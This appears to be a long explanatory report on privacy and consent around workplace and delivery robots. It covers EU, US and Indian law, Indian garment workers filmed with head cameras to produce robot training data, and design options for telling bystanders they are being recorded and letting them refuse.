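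One of the coming duties, in Article 26 of the AI Act, could conflict with the Amazon ruling. It will require employers to keep a high-risk system's automatic logs for at least six months, while the French judges thought 31 days was too long to keep productivity indicators. The article makes an exception where data protection law provides otherwise, but a cautious employer might still keep everything and cite the AI Act as the reason. Such an employer would do better to keep records of how the system behaved, such as software versions, warnings and faults, and remove the workers' identities early.

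#### The ban on inferring emotions

The AI Act bans AI that infers people's emotions at work from biometric data, such as faces, voices or movements, except for medical or safety reasons. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* explains that lawmakers doubted whether the technology works and worried about employers' power over workers. Regulators had already objected under the GDPR. In 2022, for example, Hungary's data protection authority ordered Budapest Bank to stop analysing emotions in recorded calls.

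Under the European Commission's guidelines on banned AI uses, a robot may detect that a worker is smiling but may not infer that he is happy, according to Biometric Update's *EU issues guidelines clarifying banned AI uses*. Tiredness and pain count as physical states rather than emotions, so a robot may detect that a forklift driver is nodding off. The safety exception covers threats to life and health, but not theft or general checks for stress or burnout. A humanoid that reported which assembly workers seemed fed up would break the rule even if the employer called it a wellbeing feature.

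Unlike most office software, a robot has to predict from a person's body movements whether they are about to step into its path, so that it can avoid a collision. The ban mentions emotions but not intentions, and the Future of Privacy Forum thinks that intentions seem to fall outside it. But the law firm Freshfields reads the Commission's guidelines as extending the ban to intentions, and notes that body postures and movements count as biometric data. If Freshfields is right, predicting a worker's next step might need the safety exception, and would surely qualify because it is done to avoid hurting the worker. Under the guidelines, an employer may not use data collected under the exception for anything else, which would be another reason to keep the predictions out of any record of the worker's performance.

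The Act does not ban a hotel or shop robot from reading customers' moods, although it classes this as high-risk. But a receptionist may stand in front of the same camera all day, and under the guidelines the employer must make sure that no employees are tracked. That requires separating staff from customers, perhaps by recognising the uniform or keeping the desk out of view.

Platform workers, such as couriers who get their jobs through an app, are better protected. An EU directive bans platforms from processing data on their emotional state, collecting data when they are not working, or using data to predict whether they will organise. Workers with ordinary contracts, such as warehouse pickers, have no equivalent list of bans. EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law.

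### American rules

The United States has no general federal law on monitoring workers. The Wiretap Act restricts recording conversations, including with a robot's microphone, but silent video of the shop floor is mostly up to the employer. Employers in almost every state can also dismiss a worker who objects, because employment there is "at will", meaning either side can end it without giving a reason.

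Some states require employers to tell workers about monitoring. Since May 2022, New York has required private employers that monitor phone calls, email or internet use to tell new staff in writing and have them acknowledge it. The law was written for computers and phones, so it probably does not cover a robot that films a packing line. Connecticut's older statute is broader and covers collecting information about employees' activities on the employer's premises by any means other than direct observation, which would include a robot's log. Neither law gives workers a way to refuse the recording.

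Colorado goes further for biometric identifiers. Since July 2025, employers there can require consent as a condition of the job only for certain purposes, such as controlling access to secure places, recording the start and end of the working day, or safety. They cannot punish a worker who refuses other uses. This is close to the European idea that consent counts only if refusing is safe, but the Colorado rule doesn't cover ordinary video or a log of where people stand.

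California has done the most. Its consumer privacy law has applied fully to employees of larger businesses since 2023, so they can ask what their employer has collected about them. Under regulations that take effect for employers on 1 January 2027, a business that uses automated technology to make important decisions about pay, promotion or dismissal must tell workers beforehand and, in some cases, let them opt out. These notice and opt-out rules apply only if the technology replaces or largely replaces human judgment, so they would not cover Marta's dismissal if a supervisor read the list of pauses and thought about it before deciding. A business that uses software to infer workers' performance from systematic observation must also assess the risks, whoever makes the decision.

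Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stronger bill, the "No Robo Bosses Act", in October 2025. It would have barred employers from relying only on automated systems to discipline or dismiss people. Another bill that year would have kept workplace surveillance tools out of break rooms and cafeterias, but the legislature did not pass it. California already bans recording in toilets and changing rooms.

The most useful American law for the safety log may be California's statute on warehouse quotas, which took effect in 2022. Large warehouse employers must tell workers what their quotas are, and may not enforce a quota that keeps them from taking breaks or using the toilet. The statute also counts time spent complying with safety rules as productive time. If Marta's employer requires pickers to stand still while a robot passes, she could argue that those 95 seconds count as productive time.

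#### Filming people who organise

The National Labor Relations Act protects most private-sector workers who act together to improve their conditions, whether or not they have a union. The National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the act, has ruled that an employer may watch open union activity but usually breaks the law by photographing or filming it without a good reason, because recording may make people afraid to take part. Giving workers the impression that they are being watched can be unlawful too.

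If a robot happens to film workers handing out leaflets while on its normal route, the law probably treats it like an ordinary security camera. If a manager sent the robot to the gate because of the leaflets, the employer would have a serious legal problem. Searching the robot's log could also intimidate workers. Three people who stop in aisle 14 at the same time every day may be planning a union drive, and the log could reveal them even if it held no pictures or sound.

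In a 2022 memo, the board's general counsel urged it to restrict intrusive electronic monitoring, but her successor withdrew the memo in February 2025. The older decisions still stand. The Act does not protect supervisors or independent contractors, so it would not help a self-employed electrician, or the shift leader if her job makes her a supervisor.

### Agreements that go beyond the law

American unions can sometimes win protections by contract that the law does not give them. The National Labor Relations Board has held that employers must bargain with a union before installing hidden cameras. The 2023 contract between UPS and the Teamsters stopped the company from filming drivers with cameras that face them. That same year, Las Vegas hotel workers in the Culinary Union won contracts that require notice of new technology and let the union bargain over tools that track workers' location.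 A robot that logged where cleaners paused in a hotel corridor would probably count as such a tool.

Other unions are more concerned with jobs than with recording. In January 2026 Hyundai Motor's union in South Korea said that no robot using new technology could enter the workplace without an agreement between the union and management. Such an agreement would be a good place to settle what the robots may store, since an employer is more willing to make concessions before the machines arrive. ÖGB likewise asks companies to involve works councils before they buy software.

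European employers' and union federations signed a framework agreement on digitalisation in 2020, which says that monitoring should have a clear purpose and collect as little data as possible. It leaves the details to national and company agreements. The Austrian Chamber of Labour, which represents about four million employees and consumers, asks for more in AK Europa's *The Rise of the Robots* (2026). It wants a right to opt out of new applications, a ban on using them to intensify surveillance or performance pressure, and negotiations between government, employers and workers over new forms of work with AI. The right to opt out would be valuable, but as in the film crew example, anyone who uses it needs a guarantee of equivalent work. Otherwise the workers most afraid for their jobs would not opt out.

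The European Economic and Social Committee's *How to integrate thousands of humanoid robots in the near future* (2026) sets out the plan for an opinion on how European industry can compete, which will also cover legal and ethical questions and the difficulties for workers. As of June 2026, the committee still described its recommendations as forthcoming. It was more specific about software that manages people in an opinion it adopted in March, which called for firm restrictions on emotional tracking, biometric surveillance and the use of workers' data for unintended purposes. The last restriction would rule out the list of Marta's pauses. The committee's opinions are not binding, but unions can use them in negotiations.

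Union contracts and works agreements mainly protect the staff they cover. A lorry driver waiting in the yard has no one to represent him in those negotiations, even though the robot's log records his pauses too. An employer that has agreed to delete its staff's entries after a few days could apply the same rule to everyone on the site, which would be simpler than working out who each outline belonged to.

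## Can workers refuse to be filmed for training robots?

Some employers film workers to train robots that are not yet in the building. Staff wear head cameras, and data companies sell the video to robot makers as egocentric data. This is video filmed from the viewpoint of a person doing a task and used to teach robots the task. Several factories in India gave workers no open way to refuse and did not tell them what the video was for.

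In October 2026, NPR reported from a textile factory in Karur, in the southern state of Tamil Nadu. A packer there who earned $90 a month was wearing a camera for the third time and said nobody had told her what it was for.

### Why robot makers want this video

Robots weld and spray-paint well but are poor at handling cloth or finding a phone in a handbag. Developers can teach such skills by having a person steer a robot remotely, which works but is slow and expensive. Simulation is cheaper, but a roboticist explains in The Wire's *Told to Train AI Models, Indian Workers Fought Back* that simulators do not reproduce the weight and softness of real objects accurately enough. Video from a camera on a worker's forehead is a compromise, because it shows real hands handling real objects but not how hard the fingers press.

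Scroll's *How Big Tech is harnessing the data of Indian factory workers* cites an estimate that robotics laboratories will spend $1.5 billion to $50 billion over two to three years on 100 million to 1 billion hours of such video. Awign, an Indian company with a network of 1.5 million gig workers, captures more than 1,000 hours a day. At 1,000 hours a day, it would need over 270 years to capture 100 million hours, which helps to explain why so many companies are recruiting.

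Filming takes place in factories, homes and studios. Objectways, a data company with offices in India and the United States, has a studio in Karur with fully furnished rooms, and changes the wallpaper after several thousand hours of filming. *Folding clothes, making coffee and sandwich* (2026), a report by the news agency AFP published in Dawn, describes an engineering graduate there who records about 90 four-minute videos a day, or six hours in total. Many of them show her folding a towel.

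Developers usually want labels as well as video. Humaid's *EgoViz-120*, a dataset of people mopping corridors and preparing food at work, comes with depth measurements, a skeleton drawn over each hand and a label for the current action. *IndEgo* (Chavan, Imgrund and colleagues, 2025) also labels workers' mistakes. These labels can help software detect when a task is going wrong, but they would also interest managers. Car-parts workers in Geekweek's *Szkolą roboty, które zabiorą im chleb. Nowa rzeczywistość pracowników fizycznych* fear that the cameras will show management every error.

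### The viral video of April 2026

In early April 2026, a video of a few dozen Indian garment workers at sewing machines spread on social media. According to Arab News' *Viral video sparks worry over Indian workers training their own replacements* (2026), at least ten wore head cameras, and a man walking past them said that everyone had put the camera on. Factory owners told Arab News that they did not film staff in this way.

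Scroll traced the cameras to a factory in Gurugram, near Delhi, owned by Pearl Global Industries, which makes clothes in several countries. The Wire interviewed 20 workers from that factory and from Pearl Apparel, an unrelated company, and attributed the cameras at both to Egolab.AI. Two teenagers founded Egolab in January, and the American company Build AI bought it in March.

Egolab offered factories a free "labour efficiency report" on their staff in exchange for letting it film. One sample report put workers' idle time at 2.2 hours a day and named a "best worker" and a "worst worker". So the same recording provided monitoring for the employer and training data for robot makers.

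Objectways also films in factories. In May, AFP saw eight people wearing the company's head cameras and smart glasses at a textile factory in Karur, which may not be the one NPR reported on. Objectways also pays people to film themselves at home. Programmes varied widely in how much workers knew and what they received.

| Who wore the camera | Did they know it was for AI? | Payment for filming |
|---|---|---|
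| Home recorder in Chennai, for Objectways | Yes | 250 rupees (over $2) an hour |
| Market vendors in Bengaluru, for Instawork | Yes | 300 rupees an hour, soon cut to 200 or less |
| Car-parts workers | At least one did | About €1 an hour on top of wages |
| Tailors at the two Pearl companies, for Egolab | Nobody told them | A carton of mango drink |

### Did the workers consent?

The tailors lacked the information that valid consent requires. Executives told some of them that the device would show what they did during their shifts. Human resources staff told others that clients would see the quality of their work, or that the video would train future employees. A manager at Pearl Apparel said senior management had not explained the purpose to him either.

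Ankush Yadav, a young tailor there, opened the cameras with his friends and played the memory cards on their phones. They found three-minute clips of their hands and voices. In December 2025, Build AI had published a dataset of 100,405 hours, split into about two million clips that average three minutes each. The tailors' clips were recorded months later, so they cannot be in that dataset, but the matching length suggests they were meant for a similar product.

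It is easy to tell workers why they are being filmed. Kava (2026), in *Bengaluru market vendors hired to train AI robots that could replace them*, reports that Instawork, a San Francisco staffing company, explained the purpose aloud to vendors in a Bengaluru market, including that robots might one day do their work. A delivery company can argue that it cannot stop every pedestrian to talk, but an employer whose staff sit in rows for eight hours cannot make that argument.

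Egolab described the people it filmed as volunteers who opted in. When Scroll asked about Pearl Global, its head of business operations said that the company had obtained consent "in our own way", and did not explain further. Workers said nobody had asked for their consent, either verbally or in writing. Veena Devi, at Pearl Apparel, took the camera off because it hurt her head, and her supervisor repeatedly told her to put it back on. Even if she had said yes, her employer's power over her job would have made that weak evidence of consent.

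Many refused quietly by removing the cameras to go to the toilet and not putting them back, or by repeatedly taking them off and on to spoil the footage. A manager said that no worker wore the camera for the full eight hours. The filming stopped after two weeks. The Wire presents this as successful resistance, and it may have been, but a worker told Scroll that the executives had originally asked for only one week. Workers at Pearl Global also stopped work twice that month, over wages. Quiet refusal gives weak protection, since the company still has everything the camera recorded before the worker took it off.

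The vendors in Bengaluru were much freer to refuse, since they run their own stalls and would have lost only the fee. Clifton Rosario of the All India Central Council of Trade Unions told Kava that their agreement does not make the arrangement legitimate, because poverty can force people into work, and he cited a 1982 Supreme Court judgment. If he meant that year's well-known ruling on construction workers, the comparison is strained, because that case concerned pay below the minimum wage. Even after the cut, the vendors' rate of 200 rupees an hour was more than twice what a tailor at Pearl Global was earning. His complaint about the lack of a written contract is much stronger, since the rate fell within days and the vendors had no document to hold the company to.

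Workers who agree to be filmed cannot always withdraw later. Instawork says contributors can leave and ask it to delete their data, but none of the vendors Kava interviewed knew this. Egolab's documents promised that workers could withdraw at any time, but a company cannot recall video it has published, as Duke found with its campus recordings. Claru's *Egocentric-100K* (2025) lists 17,000 downloads of Build AI's dataset. The dataset's Apache 2.0 licence lets anyone copy and reuse it, and the publisher cannot revoke that permission.

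### Agreeing to train a replacement

Sushmitha, a tailor with a shop in the Bengaluru market, knew that a robot might take her work. Asked whether she was comfortable with that, she said, "Doesn't feel okay. But we are getting paid for it now". She consented, though reluctantly. Sonu Kumar, a tailor at Pearl Global, said he would have preferred not to wear the camera if he had known it was for training a robot. The false explanations matter because knowing the purpose would have changed his answer.

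The companies dispute that the workers are harming themselves. Ravi Shankar, the head of Objectways, accepts that robots will take over some jobs "so humans can go and do better things". Manish Agarwal of Humyn Labs, another Indian data company, expects people and robots to work together, and imagines a welder in India managing a welding robot in Prague. Neither explains how a packer on $90 a month would get one of the better jobs. Subimal Bhattacharjee, a technology policy adviser, told Arab News that the gains would go to American or Chinese companies while vulnerable workers lost out.

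It is uncertain how soon any of this will happen. Several tailors doubted that a robot could sew a coat properly. Astha Kapoor of the Aapti Institute, a research group in Bengaluru, also doubts that robots will take over Indian garment factories soon, and suspects an investment bubble.

Even a fully informed worker has little control over this risk. If Kumar refuses, the company can film the tailor at the next machine, and a robot trained on her video could compete for his job just as well. If he agrees, he also helps train a competitor for tailors in other factories, who have no say. Kapoor therefore argues for collective data rights instead of relying only on individual consent. Her argument is strongest on jobs. On privacy, each worker still needs a personal right to refuse, because a union could otherwise agree to head cameras for workers who don't want them.

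### Who gets the money?

Laboratories expect to spend $15 to $50 on each hour of video, assuming the low figures in the spending estimate go together and so do the high ones. A home recorder paid 250 rupees an hour gets at most about a sixth of that. The rest has to cover cameras, rejected footage and labelling as well as profit. Even so, she would earn the Karur packer's monthly wage in about a week of full-time filming.

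Factory workers are often left out of agreements to film them. GoodElectronics' *Indian factory workers raise concerns over AI data collection and automation*, summarising an investigation by the *Guardian*, says that factories were paid but workers reported receiving nothing. The data companies replied that they had permission from management and had compensated the factories. Management's permission gives a company access to the building, but it does not replace permission from the people in the video.

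Pasi (2026) argues in *Egocentric Data Collection and India's Governance Gap* that one shift now yields two products, a garment and a dataset for a separate market. The wage was set for the first, though an employer might say that it owns whatever is produced in the hours it pays for. Copyright would probably not help the worker, because Indian law treats a film's producer as its author, and the producer here would be the company that organised the filming. A contract could give workers an extra hourly rate, or a share each time the company licenses the recordings. The hourly rate is easier to enforce, because a tailor can't check how often a company in San Francisco has sold her video.

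### The people nobody asked

A head camera also films whoever is near the wearer. If 36 people sat in the hall in the viral video and ten wore cameras, the other 26 could appear in the footage without wearing one themselves. Build AI's published dataset used wide-view fisheye cameras, so a colleague at the next machine may well be in the frame.

Scroll found that Egolab's sample report used such footage. The report counted workers from different stations as socialising because they had gathered near the wearer of camera 2 between 2:00 and 3:30 pm. A colleague who had refused a camera could therefore still appear in a report on idleness, and a group discussing a strike could too. One worker said he could not talk to his spouse while wearing the device because it could pick up their conversation.

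In the Bengaluru market, a camera worn by a grocer named Nagraj filmed customers handing over money. If he served 15 customers an hour, the camera would film 75 of them in a five-hour session, though only he had agreed to the recording.

In 2026 Pronto, an Indian company that sends cleaners and cooks to people's homes, tested having its workers wear cameras during household jobs to train AI. Rai (2026) reports that Pronto told the press the pilot covered 0.1% of customers and required the customer's consent. The digital rights group SFLC.in notes in *The unspoken cost of advancing Physical AI* that it is unclear whether the workers had a choice, and that they seem to have received no extra pay. Guests and children in the house may not have been asked either.

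Pronto also promised to blur faces and delete footage within 48 hours. SFLC.in objects that the company could not train AI on video it had deleted. Pronto could still train on a blurred copy or measurements of the workers' hands if it kept them, but then the promise would cover less than customers would assume.

Egolab says it blurs faces and mutes voices in the data it passes on. Yadav heard voices on the memory cards, which proves that the company collected them, but not that buyers received them.

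### What Indian law will require from May 2027

India's main privacy statute would forbid much of this, but the relevant parts are not yet in force. *The Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023* (India Code, 2023) takes effect in three stages. The definitions and the provisions setting up the Data Protection Board, which will hear complaints, came into force on 13 November 2025. Registration of consent managers, companies that help people give and withdraw consent, followed a year later. The rules on notice, consent, employment and erasure start on 13 May 2027.

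Chambers' *MeitY plans to cut short DPDP compliance timeline* reports that the government proposed in January 2026 to bring the last stage forward to November. But a government notice by NeGD (2026) announced only the consent managers, and in September Sharma's *The $1 trillion digital ambition hits its regulatory clock* (2026) still gave the May date. Almost none of the Act was in force when Egolab told factories that its filming complied with it.

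From May, a company will need either consent or one of the Act's "legitimate uses". Consent must be free, specific, informed and unconditional, and the person must give it through a clear action. The request must be available in English or any of the 22 languages listed in the constitution, which matters in factories whose staff come from distant states. In a dispute, the company must prove that it gave notice and obtained consent, so Egolab would need much more documentation for its "own way".

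Section 7(i) lets an employer process staff data without consent "for the purposes of employment" or to protect itself from loss or liability. Economic Laws Practice's *Processing employee-related data* (2026) notes that a 2022 draft used the phrase "purposes related to employment" and listed performance assessment as an example. The firm reads the new wording as requiring a closer link to employment, as there is in paying salaries. It thinks an employer that shared staff data with affiliates for marketing would need consent. Selling video of staff to a robot company is even less closely linked to employment, so the firm's reading suggests that it would need consent too.

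Pasi agrees that the section does not cover the sale, but thinks it could plausibly cover the productivity report, as protection against loss. The Act defines loss broadly enough to include a missed chance to earn money, so an employer could try this argument. But the Act's examples are corporate espionage and leaked trade secrets, which look very different from workers chatting at their sewing machines in the afternoon. A careful employer would ask for consent to the AI training separately, and would let staff refuse it regardless of what was decided about monitoring.

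There are larger gaps:

- The right to have data erased belongs to people who have consented to its use. A tailor whom nobody asked, or a colleague in the background, could complain to the Board that the company had no legal ground, but could not use the ordinary erasure right.
- Withdrawing consent does not make earlier use unlawful, so a model trained before the withdrawal could stay as it is.
- The government may exempt classes of startups from the duties to give notice and erase data. Many of the companies collecting this video are startups.
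- The Act covers processing abroad only if it relates to offering goods or services to people in India. An American laboratory that trains a robot on the packer's video is not offering her anything, so her rights would lie mainly against the company that filmed her.

The last gap would be smaller if the buyer were in Europe, because the GDPR covers a European company's use of personal data wherever the people recorded live.

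Companies may also argue that the footage is not personal data. Kapoor takes this view of egocentric data, arguing that whose hand is sewing makes no difference to a robot's training. That may be right for hand positions with no link to anyone. It is hard to accept for the original recordings, because the team at Pearl Global wrote down each camera's serial number next to the worker's factory ID. Pasi notes that the Act does not specify when processed video stops being personal.

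If a worker consented to being filmed before May 2027, the company must send her a notice afterwards and may keep using the footage until she withdraws her consent. If she never consented, the company will need a legal ground from that date even to keep video that identifies her.

### Government, unions and brands

India's IT ministry has reportedly looked into Pronto's pilot. OECD's *India Probes AI Data Collection Practices Amid Privacy Concerns* (2026) also describes a ministry investigation, prompted by consent concerns, into the use of wearable hardware to collect robot training data. Neither inquiry had led to a published penalty or rule for factories by early December. In *DPDP Dilemma*, Verma (2026) asks whether the Data Protection Board is ready even for consent managers.

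Amarjeet Kaur, who leads the All India Trade Union Congress, does not oppose the technology but wants protection for workers' livelihoods and dignity. According to her federation, only 80 million of India's 670 million workers have employment protections. A union could bargain for equivalent work for anyone who declines to wear a head camera, a written pay rate, and a ban on using the video to rank staff, but most of the people being filmed have no union.

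The clothing brands could act sooner. Pearl Global supplies Zara, Ralph Lauren, Gap and Primark, according to The Wire. A brand that already inspects its suppliers for fire exits and overtime could also require them to give workers a written explanation and a real chance to refuse before anyone wears a camera, and its inspectors could ask the tailors whether this happened.

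## How can a fleet tell people it is recording and let them say no?

A delivery robot passes most people only once, for a few seconds. In that time, the fleet operator has to tell them they are being recorded and let them refuse. Researchers have built working prototypes for refusing, but these either work only within a few metres or require the bystander to carry a device. Most people would be better protected if the robot blurred everyone from the start.

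### What do bystanders want?

*Privacy Communication Patterns for Domestic Robots* (Windl, Leusmann and colleagues, 2024) reports three studies on household robots. In an online survey, 90 people read descriptions of 12 smart assistants and worried more about the ones that could move freely and handle objects. Then 22 people in focus groups came up with 86 ways for a robot to show that its camera, microphone or internet connection was off. In the third study, 1,720 people each rated one of these ideas, about 20 people per idea.

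The idea that scored best for privacy was a robot that physically covers its camera. Eight of the ten best ideas overall physically stopped a sensor from working, while the other two only signalled that it was off. One focus group member liked barriers because they work even if people can't trust the company. But the raters imagined owning the robot, and an owner can tell it to cover its camera, which a bystander usually can't do.

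In *Is it always watching?* (2025), an interview study of social robots in the home, one participant raised a bystander's worry, asking how much privacy they would give up "by just being in the environment with that robot".

*Privacy-Enhancing Technology and Everyday Augmented Reality* (O'Hagan, Saeghe and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 102 people about 11 things an augmented reality headset might do near them. These headsets add digital images to what the wearer sees. People's answers depended on the purpose and on who was wearing the headset. If a stranger's headset was going to capture them in 3D, more than 80% wanted it to leave them out by default. For most uses, over 70% liked the idea of setting their preferences in advance and having headsets apply them automatically. In the most intrusive cases, nearly half wanted to see in real time what the headset was doing if nobody had asked for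 their consent. Most respondents came from online groups for headset enthusiasts, and 80% were under 35, so the wider public may want something different.

*Mind the Gap* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 293 bystanders and 232 current or potential wearers of camera glasses in China. Only 41% of the bystanders thought the small recording light on the glasses was sufficient, and 72% wanted a sound. Depending on the place, between 52% and 80% said they would avoid the camera. Bystanders also expected wearers to ask permission before recording more often than wearers were willing to do so, and the gap was especially wide for strangers in a gym.

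The researchers then interviewed ten pairs of people about 12 privacy tools. Each pair consisted of a researcher or designer and an experienced glasses user. The tool that automatically stops recording in sensitive places scored highest for privacy. One user was unimpressed by tools that only inform people, and asked, "I know, but can I stop it?"

### Do findings about glasses apply to robots?

The complaints about recording lights on camera glasses apply only partly to delivery robots. Camera glasses look like ordinary glasses, while a delivery robot is easy to notice and has room for a large sign, a bright lamp and a loudspeaker. But people who notice the robot still don't know whether it is storing video.

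O'Hagan and colleagues point out that a headset needs its cameras to track its position, so a shutter over the lens would disable it. A moving robot needs its cameras too, so people who refuse to be recorded can only stop the operator from keeping the video.

The interviews are least useful for robots on the question of how people can refuse recording. One glasses user thought it would be simplest to tell the wearer "don't record me", but a robot has no wearer. All 20 interviewees were researchers, designers or glasses users, so nobody took part simply as a bystander. None of the users chose hand gestures as a tool for public places, and one said that asking everyone for permission was impractical. That is a fair objection from someone filming a holiday, whose video would suffer, but a delivery company loses much less by discarding four seconds of sidewalk footage.

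### Ways to give notice

**Signs.** A person with normal eyesight can just make out 1.5 cm letters from ten metres, and needs larger ones to read comfortably while walking. A small robot has room for a camera symbol and a word or two at that size, but not to explain why the company records or how long it keeps the recordings. Blind people and small children can't read the sign, and neither can anyone across the road whom the camera can still film. The robot also needs the sign on every side, or people it overtakes will see the sign only after the robot has passed.

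**Lights.** The bystanders whom Wang and colleagues surveyed thought recording lights were too small, hard to see in bright surroundings and meaningless to people who did not know them. A robot's light can be bigger, but people still have to learn what it means. If the cameras run all the time, as Serve says they do in Australia, a "camera on" light never goes out, and people soon learn nothing from it. A light that showed when the robot was storing video would be more useful, but blind people would not see it and some children would not know what it meant.

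A **sound** reaches blind people and anyone looking at a phone. It misses deaf people, people wearing headphones and people across a busy road, and a toddler will hear it but not know what it means. It could also annoy residents. If 40 robots a day passed a café and beeped at each of the ten people sitting outside, the owner would hear 400 beeps. A single short tone when the robot starts storing video would be less annoying.

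**QR codes** can link to a full privacy notice, as in the layered approach that the EU's top court accepted for ticket inspectors. But a code 5 cm wide usually scans from only about half a metre away, so a pedestrian would have to stop the robot and bend down, which gives its cameras their best view of her face. Blind people may not find the code, and children often have no phone. Posters with the same code in shop windows along the route would at least give people time to scan it.

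**A public map of routes** is the only one of these options that can warn people before they leave home. It does not reach visitors, children or anyone who has never heard of the robots. A plain list of streets and hours would work with a blind person's screen reader and be less useful to thieves than a map of live positions. None of the surveys above tested a map, so we don't know how many people would look at one.

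**Turning the camera away** needs no words, and people can see it from a distance. Blind people miss it, and a small child may not connect it with filming. The evidence on whether it reassures anyone is mixed. Windl and colleagues found that a robot facing the wall got the lowest privacy score of all 86 ideas. However, their paper describes this idea in one place as a way to block the camera and in another as a way to block the microphone, which turning away would hardly do. *For You, Not for Everyone* (Nilgar, Dietrich and Van Laerhoven, 2026) cites an experiment in which people worried less about being observed when a robot turned its back.

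In one study, 40 people took a language lesson from a robot while a stranger sat nearby. For half of them, the robot turned its body and screen away from the stranger before showing criticism, and these learners rated it as more aware of privacy. So people notice when a robot turns and attach meaning to it, but here the turn protected the user's privacy from the bystander.

A sidewalk robot can't turn all its cameras away while driving (Starship's robots have twelve), but it could cover them while parked outside a restaurant. A humanoid that turns only its head away could mislead people, because many assume that a robot with a face sees only what is in front of it.

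An operator can combine several of these, and South Korea's Article 25-2 accepts a light, a sound or a signboard. But notice can also mainly benefit the company. *Effects of privacy warning on the intention to disclose personal information* (Aryania, Huertas-Garcia and colleagues) reports on more than 100 people who talked to a robot designed for public spaces. Those who heard privacy warnings accepted the robot more readily, but overall they did not disclose significantly less about themselves. An operator that sees few objections after putting up signs should therefore not assume that people have thought about the recording and agreed to it.

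### Ways to refuse

Al Aaraj and Markopoulou (*BLINDSPOT*, 2025) built a system on an ordinary smartphone that blurs a bystander's face when she asks. They tested a hand gesture, a worn light and a radio tag as ways to ask. The table shows how often each worked for a person walking past in normal indoor light.

| Signal | At 3 m | At 6 m | At 10 m | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand swipe | 90% | Out of range | Out of range | 0.2 seconds |
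| Blinking light | 90% | 85% | 80% | 0.7 seconds |
| Radio tag | 95% | 100% | 95% | 2 seconds |

Each figure rests on 20 attempts, so the gap between 95% and 100% is a single failure.

#### Hand signals and speech

In BLINDSPOT, a bystander swipes a hand across her face from left to right to ask for blurring, and from right to left to cancel it. The software registers a swipe if her palm moves far enough within 0.3 seconds. It then compares the sizes of the hand and face in the picture to check that they are equally far away, so that someone standing in front of her can't make the request for her.

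People can gesture for free and without a phone, but they have to know the gesture, see the robot and have a hand available. Researchers have not settled on one gesture. *Cardea* (2016), an earlier prototype, used an open palm for "do not photograph me" and a victory sign for "you may photograph me". Gestures are also easy to confuse with ordinary movement. With six people moving about, BLINDSPOT blurred or unblurred someone by mistake in 9% of trials.

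Saying no aloud would suit a blind person or someone pushing a pram with both hands. But a robot can respond to "don't film me" only if its microphone is always on, which may worry the same people. The software would have to run on the robot itself, listen for a few phrases and discard everything else immediately. BLINDSPOT did not include speech, which would be hard to recognize on a noisy street.

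#### Phones that refuse automatically

*PoliteCamera* (2020) is a system in which a photographer's phone alerts other phones nearby. Anyone who wants to stay out of the picture sends back a request with a description of their facial features, which the photographer's phone uses to find and blur them. Opting out therefore requires giving this information to a stranger.

BLINDSPOT's tag avoids this by using ultra-wideband, a short-range radio technology that some phones already have. When the bystander asks for blurring, the camera phone measures the tag's distance and direction, calculates where the tag is in the picture, and blurs the face there. No bystander's face leaves the device, and nobody has to register. Four of the five people who tried all three signals liked the tag best, mostly because nobody else could see them using it.

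For a robot, the tag's longer range more than makes up for its delay. Suppose a robot and a pedestrian approach each other at a combined 2.4 metres per second. If the tag starts signalling at ten metres, the robot accepts the refusal when they are about five metres apart. If the pedestrian instead swipes at three metres, the refusal takes effect at two and a half.

The tag excludes people without a suitable phone, including most small children. All robots and phones would also have to use the same signal, and no such standard exists. If a phone broadcast its refusal with a fixed number, a fleet could follow the phone's owner from street to street, so the number would have to change often.

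#### Worn markers

BLINDSPOT's second device is a small light that blinks a coded message, which the camera reads. It never triggered by accident, but it was less reliable in strong light. At ten metres it worked 85% of the time for a person standing still in normal light, and 65% in the brightest test. BLINDSPOT describes that test as a sunny day outdoors, at 1,000 lux. Real sunlight is often 50 times as bright, so the device might do much worse on a summer sidewalk.

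Markers also make bystanders responsible for protecting themselves. *Securing Bystander Privacy in Mixed Reality While Protecting the User Experience* (2023) notes that people prefer systems that let them signal, but that someone without the token may get no protection. One glasses user told Wang and colleagues that gestures meant "transferring the burden to the victim".

#### Zones where recording stops

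An operator can draw boundaries on the robot's map around places such as clinics, schools, shelters and changing rooms. Inside these areas the robot still senses people to avoid them, but it stores no video and sends none to be labelled, so bystanders don't have to do anything to opt out.

The interviewees who rated zones highest also saw practical problems with using them in glasses, since GPS can't tell which floor someone is on and constant location checks would drain the battery. Robots have larger batteries, and many already use LiDAR to locate themselves precisely. The researchers measured what people thought of the idea but did not test whether a device reliably stopped recording at a boundary. Zones also don't help someone who objects to being filmed outside them.

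### The paradox of the register

A register would let people refuse once instead of at every encounter. *An Exploration of User and Bystander Attitudes About Mobile Live-Streaming Video* (2019) proposed a "Do Not Record" database to which people would send a picture of their face. Streaming apps would compare everyone on camera with the database and blur the matches. *Cardea*, a similar system, used a cloud server to recognise people who had registered and look up their wishes.

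To recognise the people who refused, the camera has to try to identify everyone. Suppose a fleet passes 10,000 people in a day, and 100 of them have registered a refusal. To find those 100, the software has to measure all 10,000 faces and compare them with the register. The other 9,900 people undergo a biometric scan only because the register exists. If the software also misses 5% of registered people, five of the 100 appear in the video anyway.

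The register is a risk because it holds the faces of the people who most want to avoid being found. Wang and colleagues interviewed a researcher about a similar system, which would tell people when their face appeared in uploaded videos. The researcher called its database "extremely dangerous".

Default redaction avoids the paradox because the software only has to find faces, not measure them to identify anyone. If the robot blurs every face it finds before storing anything, the 100 people who would have refused are covered, and so are the other 9,900. A company that needs clear faces for training can pay volunteers who agree to be filmed. Zones also avoid the paradox, since the robot only needs to know its own position.

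A robot that blurs faces may miss some, and Al Aaraj and Markopoulou warn that AI models may be able to identify people with blurred faces from their clothing, body shape and surroundings. Blanking out the whole body is safer, but it removes much of what the company wants to learn about how pedestrians move. A reasonable compromise is to blur every face by default and blank out anyone who refuses.

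### One encounter, step by step

Suppose an operator works this way, and one of its robots meets the woman with the dog. The robot drives at 1 metre per second and she walks at 1.4. The robot's lamp is amber, which means it is recording.

1. **Ten metres apart.** The robot detects a person and gives her a temporary number, 17. It blurs her face and holds the video in memory without saving it yet.
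2. **Four metres apart, 2.5 seconds later.** She raises an open palm. Her hand is still too far away for the software to read, but it can detect the raised arm, and the robot brakes.
3. **Three metres apart, at 3 seconds.** The robot has stopped. The software recognises the palm and checks that the hand and the face are equally far away.
4. **At 3.2 seconds.** The lamp turns blue and the robot says "Not recording you", so she knows without taking out her phone.
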